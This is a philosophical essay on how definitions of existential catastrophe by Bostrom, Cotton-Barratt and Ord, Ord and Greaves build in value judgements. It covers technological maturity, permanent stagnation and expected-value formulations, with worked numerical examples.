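# Value judgements in definitions of existential catastrophe

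## The standard definitions and what makes a definition value-laden

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of what humanity could still achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 under the name "existential risk", and researchers now apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Human extinction is the clearest case, but researchers also count some futures in which people survive, such as under a permanent world dictatorship, because they think such a future would be about as bad as having no future at all. Including these futures makes the term hard to define. People with very different values can agree on whether humans are extinct, but whether survivors live in a world bad enough to qualify depends, at least in part, on what a good world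 would have been.

### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

An existential risk is a risk that an existential catastrophe will occur, so the risk can be real even if the catastrophe never happens, or never could. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not rule out that outcome with the knowledge they had. Some authors confuse the two terms. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the vocabulary by the research group Convergence Analysis, cites a pandemic model that gives each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". The phrase presumably refers to extinction,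 since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of that.

An event can be an extinction, an existential catastrophe, or both. An asteroid that killed everyone next year would be both. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a philosopher's survey of possible definitions, Greaves (2023) points out that the heat death of the universe will end humanity if nothing else does first, and that if people lasted until then, their extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions.

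A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, usually measured in deaths, from which humanity might recover. The review article *Extinction of the human species* describes the term as lacking a single crisp definition, and some global catastrophes would lead to extinction. A world war fought with conventional weapons probably would not. Bostrom lists such a war among what he calls endurable risks, along with a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years, though he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. If the same regime lasted forever, it would move into the existential category, even though its treatment of people on any given day would be the same.

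### Four wordings, 2002 to 2020

Bostrom revised his first definition a decade later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). Most people now quote this version, and other authors usually date it 2013, when the journal *Global Policy* published the paper. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then suggested a replacement. Their paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), defines existential catastrophe first, then defines existential risk in terms of it. Ord gives the shortest definition in *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers.

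| | On the end of humanity | On loss short of that |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" | "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" |
| Bostrom, 2013 | "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" | "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | no separate clause | "loss of a large fraction of expected value" |
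| Ord, 2020 | no separate clause | "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" |

Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to "potential" without an adjective to separate good possibilities from bad ones. He comes closest to giving a standard slightly earlier in the paper, where he explains that the victims of a "terminal" risk either die or lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. This makes the victims' own aspirations the standard, but that is not enough for his classification of catastrophes. One type, the "shriek", is a future in which humanity's descendants reach a technologically advanced "posthuman" state that contains only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom concedes that we cannot tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. But he thinks some cases would qualify under most reasonable interpretations, such as a future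 in which a single selfish mind, copied from a brain into a computer and then vastly enhanced, has remade the world to suit itself.

By 2013, Bostrom had moved the difficulty into the definition itself by adding the word "desirable". He also added "premature", so that a very late extinction no longer qualifies, and replaced "curtail" with the stronger "destruction".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord object to treating potential as something humanity either has or has lost. They imagine a totalitarian regime from which there is a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so Bostrom's wording seems to exclude the regime, even though people worried about existential risk want to prevent such regimes. They therefore define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A takeover that leaves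 a one per cent chance of escape then qualifies as soon as it happens. But dropping the requirement of permanence has a drawback. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life from 2200 on returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the episode is an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition but not under Bostrom's. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about and want in the world, and that "desirable future development" had the same role in Bostrom's definition.

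Ord's 2020 definition restores potential and removes nearly everything else. It omits the extinction clause because extinction already destroys all potential, and for this reason Greaves regards Ord's definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent. It also omits "permanent", though Ord makes clear that he intends it. It drops "desirable" too, but the value judgement Bostrom expressed with that word is now part of what "potential" means, so the definition is not a neutral count of what humanity can and cannot still do. Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and one kind of bad future is a civilisation that survives in a form "with little or no value".

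### Evaluative and descriptive definitions

A definition is evaluative if nobody can apply it without judging what is good or bad, and descriptive if establishing the facts is enough. A nurse can apply "a dose above 10 mg" with only a measurement, but to apply "a harmful dose" she also needs a view about what counts as harm, such as whether drowsiness harms a patient who cannot sleep. Greaves similarly calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. The distinction does not imply that value judgements are arbitrary or that there are no moral facts. Someone who believes that some futures are objectively better than others can accept it and add that "desirable" can be applied correctly or incorrectly.

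Many ordinary words both describe and evaluate. If Max calls Jane courageous, he describes her as willing to face risk and praises her for it. Calling a killing a murder both describes and condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the phrase to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples include treachery and brutality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that, for Williams, a thick concept is "guided by the world", because whether it applies correctly depends on the facts, and also "action-guiding", because it usually indicates a reason to do or avoid something. Thin concepts such as good, wrong and ought evaluate without describing much, while concepts such as red and water only describe.

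"Catastrophe" is a thick word, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and "destruction" and "development" arguably are too. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such words can be replaced with neutral ones. R. M. Hare thought that we could in principle remove the disapproval from "rude" and be left with a description that picks out the same acts. John McDowell argued that this fails for a word like "chaste". An anthropologist who could not understand, even in imagination, why a community admires chastity could learn which cases its members had labelled so far and still be unable to say what they would call the next one. If McDowell's argument also applies to "desirable development", a list of factual conditions could still be useful, but it would reliably match the judgements behind it only in the cases its drafters thought of.

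The 10 mg rule fails to match harm in this way, since 8 mg may injure a child and 12 mg may have no effect on a patient with high tolerance. Greaves makes the corresponding point about existential catastrophe. An author can replace evaluative language with descriptive language that she believes picks out the important cases, and this often helps people concentrate on those cases. But her choice of description relies on her own values and beliefs about the world, and somebody with different ones may think she has changed the subject. Greaves's example is a condition of permanence, which would exclude the sadist from the definition and would be added because no realistic threat resembles the sadist.

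### Why people study a concept, and what falls under it

A definition is evaluative only if values help to settle which events it covers. A hospital may set a 10 mg limit because its staff want to avoid harm, but deciding whether 12 mg breaks that limit requires no value judgement. Similarly, people study existential catastrophes because such events would be terrible, as Greaves says, but it does not follow that the definition itself must contain evaluative concepts.

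Bostrom has held both positions about the same event. Suppose that humanity, persuaded by Schopenhauer that it is better not to exist, stops having children. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if Schopenhauer's view really were correct, this should not count as an existential disaster, because the definition of sudden extinction contains the implicit assumption that being alive is not worse. So a value decides the case. In the later paper Bostrom counts every premature human extinction, including any that are relatively benign according to some theory of value, and says outright that a catastrophe need not be bad all things considered to meet the definition. There the value only explains the interest. (The same paper also describes a risk as a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, so that what is to count as risky at all depends on an evaluation. The two remarks sit awkwardly together, since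 a pessimist who welcomed extinction would then face an existential catastrophe without any risk of one.)

The rest of the definition allows no such separation. In the clearest example, which is Bostrom's own, humanity makes a smooth transition to a flourishing posthuman world, but it takes eighty years, and by then almost everyone now alive has died. Most people would call that a success. Yet if "desirable" means in large part that people now living get to enjoy that world, the delay is an existential catastrophe. The facts are the same either way, so whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on what one values. Bostrom leaves the underlying problem open.

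When people disagree about values, the kind of definition they use affects what they argue about. Totalism holds that, as far as welfare goes, an outcome is as good as the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, so an early extinction that prevents trillions of happy lives is an enormous loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and failing to create happy people is no loss in itself. If both sides use a descriptive definition, such as premature extinction, they agree about which events are existential catastrophes and argue about how bad those events are. If they use "loss of a large fraction of expected value" instead, they argue about whether a painless extinction is an existential catastrophe, though they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible. Greaves does not think either kind of definition clearly makes for better discussion.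 But the second kind makes estimates of existential risk harder to interpret, because two forecasters with the same beliefs about the future may report different probabilities if their values lead them to forecast different sets of events.

### The words that may carry a judgement

Six expressions in Bostrom's 2013 wording may be value-laden: *premature*, *intelligent life*, *drastic*, *potential*, *desirable* and *development*. They do not all carry values in the same way.

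An extinction is premature only relative to some point in time. Bostrom sets that point at technological maturity, when a civilisation's capabilities come close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, exempts extinctions that come after humanity has fulfilled its potential. Whether a civilisation has reached technological maturity is a factual question once that test has been chosen, but deciding whether humanity has fulfilled its potential requires a view of what fulfilment would be. Greaves counts definitions in terms of premature extinction as purely descriptive, which is right only if the point is set by a factual test like Bostrom's.

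Bostrom's definition refers to *intelligent life* rather than *Homo sapiens* because he sees no reason to suppose that the biological species is what we have reason to value. Our descendants could therefore change beyond recognition without catastrophe. Ord keeps the word "humanity" but broadens it. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that humans matter to the definition because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that any new moral agents we create should count as humanity too. These values explain the choice of category, and they start to affect what counts as extinction when machines replace people. Greaves adds "sentient" to her definition of extinction, so a takeover by intelligent machines without feelings would count as extinction. Under Bostrom's wording it arguably would not, and would have to qualify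 as a loss of potential instead.

Judging whether humanity has lost a *drastic* share of its *potential* requires some way of comparing the value of different futures. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, and Greaves, discussing the fraction of expected value that must be lost, says that 90 per cent would do and 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Authors also differ on whether potential means the best possible future, the expected one or the whole range of options. The range alone is not an adequate measure, because it includes atrocities. If humanity became permanently unable to build a slave state, it would have fewer options, but presumably nobody would regret it.

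*Desirable* is an openly evaluative word with almost no descriptive content. *Development* is less obviously evaluative because it sounds like a description of change, but it usually also signals approval of the change's direction. For Bostrom, that direction includes the transformation of human beings, and he writes that permanently ruling out any such transformation may itself be an existential catastrophe. This reflects transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human biology. Someone content with present human biology could agree with Bostrom about every fact and still not consider it a catastrophe to rule out such changes.

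If transhumanism and totalism enter the definition at all, they do so through the choice of what counts as development and the weighing of one future against another. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two critics of the field, include a third view in what they call its techno-utopian approach. This is strong longtermism, which holds that the best option in many important decisions is the one with the best expected effect on the far future. It concerns how much prevention should matter to us compared with everything else, so one could reject it and still agree with Bostrom about which events are existential catastrophes.

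## Technological maturity as the measure of success

Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes in 2002 and again, under new names, in the 2013 paper. Both times, his main distinction was whether humanity reaches a certain level of technology. If it never does, the outcome is a catastrophe however well people live. Once it has, an outcome is a catastrophe only if things go badly by some further standard. So most of what his definition implies about a good future depends on which level he chooses and why.

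### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 names for four types of existential risk come from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends and from the title of a book on general relativity. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. In a crunch, human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into "posthumanity", which he describes as a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours. In a shriek, humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

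A crunch can happen in several ways. Survivors of a disaster might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had already burned the coal and oil that were easy to reach. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use advanced surveillance to stay in power and block further progress. Or the step to posthumanity might prove too difficult, which Bostrom calls "technological arrest". In that case nobody does anything wrong, and the only failure is that posthumanity never arrives. Bostrom notes that, because of how he defines existential risk, failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, so without technology we would have no chance of avoiding one.

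That conclusion follows from the definition alone. Suppose someone proposes that humanity would be safest if it gave up advanced technology. She may well be wrong, since a low-technology society could not deflect an asteroid. But under the 2002 definition she is wrong whatever the evidence about asteroids, because a humanity that lived safely without the technology would still have suffered a crunch.

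Bostrom's definition of a shriek includes the word "desirable", but his definition of a crunch does not. He admits that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, but makes no such admission about crunches. This difference affects how he treats two world governments. A government that halts technology below the posthuman level causes a crunch, regardless of how its subjects live. An intolerant government in a posthuman world causes a shriek only if it realises no more than a very small part of the good things such a world could contain.

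### The classes of 2013

In the later paper, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, the near-maximum level of capability he also uses to decide whether an extinction is premature. The old classes roughly correspond to the new ones.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
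| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Shriek, and some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good | Other whimpers |

Stagnation has three subclasses. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, it may repeatedly collapse and recover, or progress may level off far below maturity, which Bostrom calls plateauing.

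A technologically mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, run working copies of human brains on computers and build artificial minds that have feelings. According to one of Bostrom's notes, it is enough that the civilisation could develop and deploy such technologies easily and quickly if it decided to, even if it never does. People who could live for a thousand years but chose to die at ninety might still belong to a mature civilisation.

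The change of measure also affects whether technological arrest counts as an existential catastrophe. If the laws of nature made greatly enhanced bodies and minds impossible, humanity would suffer a crunch by the 2002 definition. By the 2013 definition, it could still reach maturity, because the feasible maximum would be lower. The later definition does not require any particular kind of being to be possible, although it still requires humanity to get close to the feasible maximum.

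### What the facts can settle

Bostrom says that we can identify extinction and stagnation by "purely descriptive criteria" but need normative criteria to identify flawed realization and subsequent ruination, which makes the concept of existential risk partly evaluative. He compares it with "democracy". We can tell without a value judgement that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but we may have to take a stand on a normative issue to classify other things.

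Bostrom is clearly right about the normative half. A realization is "dismally" flawed if it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have achieved. One of his examples is a world in which machines have replaced us and have no conscious experience. It might be enormously rich and capable, but arguably none of that would matter to anyone there. Another world has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. Whether this second world counts as dismally flawed depends entirely on what one thinks the ingredients are. But Bostrom expects general agreement that a few people living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology they do not use, would be a dismal outcome.

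The descriptive half is also defensible, if we ask only how to tell whether a society has stagnated. We would compare its capabilities with the feasible maximum. One can record what people want without approving of it, so this comparison can be descriptive even though economists measure productivity with prices, which reflect what people want. "Close to the maximum" is vague, but a vague term need not express a value judgement, as "tall" shows. The main difficulties are practical, since nobody knows what the maximum is or can observe that a society will never reach it.

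Any extinction before technological maturity counts as an existential catastrophe, so the facts are enough to classify it. A later extinction is not premature, and may be ruination or no catastrophe at all. Bostrom counts an end forced by hard physical limits, such as the heat death of the universe, as an "existential success" if humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential for desirable development. To classify an extinction after maturity, we therefore have to judge whether humanity had realised enough of its potential.

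A bigger problem with calling stagnation a descriptive class is that facts can settle whether a society has stagnated, but not whether stagnation belongs on a list with extinction. Suppose a biographer lists "never leaving one's village" next to "dying at twenty" among the ways a life can be ruined. Anna is ninety, has never left her village, and has enjoyed her life. We don't need a theory of the good life to establish that she never left, but we do need one to claim that staying ruined her life.

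Bostrom includes stagnation on his list because of a claim about value. He writes that losing the opportunity to reach technological maturity would be "a prima facie enormous loss", because a mature civilisation could produce outcomes that would plausibly be of great value, such as astronomical numbers of very long and fulfilling lives. It would get more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and space colonisation would give it far more of both. He adds in a note that a stagnant humanity might also be unable to survive once the ageing sun has made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. He concludes that stagnation is comparable in seriousness to extinction, since it may involve a similarly enormous loss of expected value.

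Bostrom's scale for the severity of risks relies on the same judgement. An existential risk has to be at least "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. A collapse into permanent misery fits this definition. But Bostrom says that a plateau may lie somewhat above the present level of technology, and people on such a plateau need not be worse off than we are. Their quality of life is drastically reduced only if the baseline is the life that mature technology would have made possible.

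### A fair society that lasts a billion years

Almost all of Bostrom's examples of stagnation contain something else that most people would hate, such as a ruined civilisation or a regime that controls its subjects with surveillance and drugs. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) imagine stagnation without these features, in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Under the techno-utopian approach, they say, this future and near-term extinction in a nuclear war both count as existential risks, and they think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

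A fair and happy society that survives but never reaches technological maturity falls under permanent stagnation, because the definition makes no exception for fairness or happiness. Bostrom regards a delay of even several million years as brief on his scale, so a fair society that stood still for a million years and then moved on would not have stagnated in his sense. A society that stood still for a billion years would use up roughly all the time the Earth has left.

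Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position in some respects. Two events can belong to one category without being equally bad, as murder and shoplifting are both crimes, and Bostrom says that moral theories may differ substantially over how bad an existential catastrophe is. He also doesn't treat every member of the category as a worst case, since he mentions that on some theories there are states much worse than death. Maturity requires only the ability to spread beyond Earth, though Cremer and Kemp write that a failure to spread qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also accepts a reasonably large part of the potential as success, whereas they write that anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" is a failure. The example still counts against him, because it depends only on the wording of the class and his claim that stagnation and extinction are comparable.

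He might reply that the class is narrower than it looks. His general definition requires the *destruction* of humanity's potential, and perhaps the people of the fair society could resume technological progress whenever they liked. If each generation considers doing so and declines, their potential is unused but not destroyed. They still never reach maturity, so the class includes them while the general definition apparently does not. Suppose instead that they cannot resume because the necessary ores are gone. Then they have lost some potential, but the definition requires the loss of potential for *desirable* development, and Cremer and Kemp dispute whether they have lost much of that. In either case, showing that a society belongs to the class does not settle whether it meets the general definition.

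The figures in the 2013 paper show why Bostrom would nevertheless expect an enormous loss. He first assumes, partly following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that at least a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a hundred years each. For biological humans spread across the reachable universe, he assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet fit for a billion people for a billion years. For minds that run on computers, he assumes that an average star lasts five billion years and can power 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain needs 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 such minds at once.

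| Future | Years of life | Lives of about 100 years | The Earthbound future as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^18 | 10^16 | all |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10^34 | 10^32 | 10^-16 |
| Software minds across the reachable universe | 10^54 | 10^52 | 10^-36 |

If value is proportional to the number of lives, the fair society achieves only 10^-36 of what a civilisation of software minds would, which is less than a nanometre compared with the width of the observable universe. By this measure, there is almost no difference between a billion good years and extinction in the next few days. The share remains tiny under other assumptions. If each life on Earth were worth a trillion of the others, it would still be only 10^-24. Bostrom considers giving his estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which would raise the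 share to about 10^-34. For readers who do not believe in conscious software, the middle row gives a share of 10^-16.

The arithmetic works only if value adds up across lives, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, no matter when people live them. Bostrom says that he assumes this for simplicity and that the assumption could be relaxed. If we relax it far enough, for instance by holding that what matters about a society is how its members live together and not how many there are, we can no longer infer anything from the factor of 10^36 about how much better the larger civilisation would be.

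Bostrom's use of the smallest of these numbers, 10^16 future lives, also creates a tension. Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be very much worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because it would also destroy the rest of a human history that might last another billion years on Earth. The fair society still has all of that history. Bostrom points out that even if we count only 10^16 future lives, reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The case for preventing extinction therefore doesn't depend on space settlement or software minds. But an argument based on numbers of lives does need them to put stagnation on the same footing as extinction, because the fair society still has those 10^16 lives.

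### Technology as a means to many ends

Someone who distrusts these numbers could still defend technological maturity as useful for almost any aim. A civilisation with mature technology could cure diseases, extend knowledge and protect itself from asteroids. Bostrom suggests that it could also relieve the suffering of wild animals, and that if this is an important value, a mature civilisation that failed to do so might count as flawed. Since maturity requires only the capability, not its use, such a civilisation could presumably also set the Earth aside for people who wanted to live exactly as Cremer and Kemp's society does, whereas their society could not offer anyone travel to other stars. Bostrom adds that we have reason to keep our options open while we are unsure what is good.

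I think this defence shows that most people would lose something through stagnation, but not that they would lose nearly as much as through extinction. Suppose that Maria cares about justice, friendship, unspoiled nature and scientific knowledge, and that the fair society would give her 60 per cent of the value that the best mature civilisation could. She would then lose 40 per cent of that value through stagnation and all of it through extinction. A loss of 40 per cent is below both thresholds that Greaves regards as reasonable, so Maria can agree that technology is extremely useful and still deny that the fair society is an existential catastrophe.

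The defence is stronger when it appeals to survival. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Burning just enough fuel to hover would keep it up a little longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. He also doubts that plateaus last, because the longer the period, the more likely a society is to either reach maturity or collapse. Unlike the people in the example, real people who chose to stagnate could not count on a billion years. But this argument makes stagnation bad because it may lead to early extinction, so a separate class of catastrophe seems unnecessary for those who survive.

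It is also doubtful that a mature civilisation could preserve the fair society within a small part of itself. In 2002 Bostrom warned that those who spend resources on activities they value, rather than on competing, may gradually lose out to those who only compete. He suggests that the losers might survive if somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly over cosmic distances, which he thinks would be hard. Otherwise, a central authority in the surrounding civilisation would have to protect them.

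Some of what people value depends on their being needed. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) supposes that the transition to superintelligent machines has gone well, and asks what would then give life meaning. Human labour is obsolete, nobody's efforts serve any practical purpose, and at technological maturity human nature itself is "entirely malleable". Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, says it explores an "existentialist" threat from such machines, whereas Bostrom's earlier *Superintelligence* explored an existential one. A farmer in the fair society grows food because her neighbours will go hungry if she doesn't. In a mature civilisation she could still grow food, but her neighbours would not need it. If she values feeding people who depend on her, the greater range of options does not include that, unless everyone around her agrees to give up other sources of food.

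Bostrom's phrase "prima facie" seems about right. We can presume that losing the chance of technological maturity is a great loss, because maturity would help with so many aims, but that presumption can be wrong in particular cases. The definition of permanent stagnation doesn't allow for these exceptions, because it counts every society that never reaches maturity as having suffered such a loss.

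### Whether Bostrom has changed his mind

Two notes to the 2013 paper add qualifications that leave the four classes unchanged. In one, Bostrom writes that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence in case it decides, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end would be better, though he considers this fairly unlikely. So he does not regard survival or growth as good in every circumstance. In the other, he warns that a system of global control strong enough to suppress dangerous inventions would itself risk permanent stagnation or a flawed realization.

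Bostrom's later work is more favourable to slowing some technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) treats a general halt to technological research as a non-starter but favours limited restrictions. He says that we would ideally want technological regress in cheap methods of enriching uranium. He would also delay dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them, a principle he first set out in 2002. That principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so it is compatible with thinking that humanity should eventually have nearly all of them. He still uses "technological maturity" in the 2019 paper, as the stage at which some destructive technologies might retain the advantage over defences.

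A more recent working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), departs further from the 2013 argument by asking when it would be best to develop superintelligence if we consider only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and in his models even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The 10^52 future lives have no weight in this calculation. This need not be a retreat from the earlier view. Bostrom explains in an opening note that he had also planned an analysis from an impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk, but put it off for reasons of length. He adds that other important factors would bear on which timeline is best all things considered.

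## Potential and expected value

Bostrom measures success by technological maturity, so his definition partly answers the question of what a good future requires. If an existential catastrophe is instead defined as an event that destroys most of the future's expected value, users of the definition have to decide for themselves what is valuable. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, associate the shift to expected value with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and relies heavily on expected value. Greaves compares definitions based on the value an event actually destroys, the expected value it destroys, and the potential it destroys. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value.

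### Value actually lost

Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as that or worse. In the simplest version of this definition, which depends on what actually happens, an event qualifies if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This is the difference in value between what will happen and what would happen if everyone died painlessly now. It includes our effects on other animals, but not the pleasures of aliens who never hear of us, because those would exist either way.

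On this version, nobody can be certain at the time that an existential catastrophe has happened. If a world dictatorship looks permanent but has a small chance of falling within a decade, there is the same small chance that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition on the internet forum LessWrong, one reader suggested the Toba supervolcano as a past example, saying it had left only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. A second reader, thinking of the value actually lost, doubted that an eruption humanity survived had destroyed most of the future's value. A third replied that extinction had been likely during the eruption, so much of the expected value was lost at that point.

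Counting actual losses also has an odd result. Suppose Tom helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes when people meet, and so which children are born, and a century later one of those children founds a permanent world dictatorship. By this count, Tom's good deed was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", but she sees no practical harm. Nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly, so nobody had a reason to stop Tom.

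We could avoid the odd result by requiring the event to include the harm, as the Boxing Day tsunami includes the deaths it caused. But that would also exclude the standard examples, since most of what humanity loses through extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the centuries afterwards. We could instead require that the harm follow predictably from the event. This excludes Tom, but it makes the definition depend on what someone could have predicted, and Greaves thinks it may then be more natural to use expected value from the start.

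### Two regimes and two catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for defining existential catastrophe by expected value, using a comparison of two totalitarian regimes. The first allows no escape and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, even though the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly classes the takeover as the catastrophe, but it is hard to apply to the second regime, which leaves a slight chance of escape. An expected-value definition can cover both cases because it treats potential as a matter of degree.

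Suppose that a free future is certain and worth 100, that life under the second regime is worth 0, and that the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 1. If escape later becomes impossible, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes because each destroys most of the expected value that exists at the time, even though the first destroys 99 units and the second only one. Their definition depends on the proportion of expected value lost, so two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in the amount they destroy.

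### Three meanings of potential

Most definitions refer to potential rather than expected value. Ord deliberately does not specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, so Greaves considers what "potential" could mean.

Perhaps the most literal reading is that potential is the value of the best future still possible. Potential could then fall but never rise, since an impossible future cannot later become possible. Skipping a party, for example, might permanently rule out a life with someone you would have met there. But Greaves points out that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. You might still meet that person elsewhere. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom, so the best possible future would be as good as before. One could count only realistic possibilities, but identifying them requires probabilities.

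This reading also fails in a more ordinary case. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. In the best future still possible, the dictatorship is overthrown and everything goes well afterwards. That future may be nearly as good as the best one possible before the takeover, so potential in this sense may have hardly fallen. Yet most people worried about existential risk would certainly count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because it shifts most of the probability from much better futures to much worse ones, even if it rules nothing out. To account for such shifts, we have to weight the value of each future by its probability, which is how we calculate expected value.

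Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action, an option Ord considers in a note. But if dictators ruled humanity, the best course would presumably include their giving up power, so a permanent dictatorship would not look like much of a loss under this definition. Greaves rejects this reading, since many of the worst scenarios are bad because we do not expect people to act well.

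That leaves expected value, and Greaves thinks it would be less confusing to use that term directly. She does not claim that her argument is watertight, and a definition based on expected value would treat unused potential much like destroyed potential. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. The fair society that could resume technological progress but never does would be an example of the second. If it is almost certain that no generation will resume progress, the society's future has nearly the same expected value as if the necessary ores had run out. Someone who thinks potential consists in having a range of open options would object to treating the two cases alike.

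### The same event on two scales

Greaves turns the definition into an inequality. In plain notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

V is a value function, which assigns a number to each possible future according to how good it is, and E[V] is its expected value. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction, such as 50 or 90 per cent. The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The brackets on the right contain the expected value that X would destroy, which is also the expected value of humanity's future. So C has to destroy at least a fraction α of the expected value that X would destroy.

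Suppose humanity will either expand into space (with a probability of 50 per cent), stay on Earth at a lasting plateau (30 per cent) or go extinct (20 per cent). Then some event makes expansion impossible, and the probability of the plateau rises to 80 per cent. For instance, debris in orbit might permanently prevent launches without harming anyone on the ground. The table gives the result for two value functions, with extinction set at 0 in both.

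| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Value of expansion | 1000 | 1 |
| Value of the plateau | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected value before the event | 500.3 | 0.77 |
| Expected value after the event | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Share of expected value lost | 99.8% | 6.5% |

With α at 50 per cent, the event is an existential catastrophe on the first scale but not on the second. The probabilities are the same in both columns, so people who agree about everything that will or might happen can still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has occurred. The formula can't be applied without a scale, but it doesn't specify which one to use.

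If we multiplied every value on the first scale by a million, or added 100 to each, the event would still destroy 99.8 per cent. The result in this example depends on how good the plateau is compared with expansion, when both are measured from extinction. With α at 50 per cent, the event counts as an existential catastrophe if the plateau is worth less than about 38 per cent as much as expansion. A person can therefore use the formula here without a complete theory of value, but she has to make this comparison, and a defender of the fair society and an enthusiast for space settlement disagree about it.

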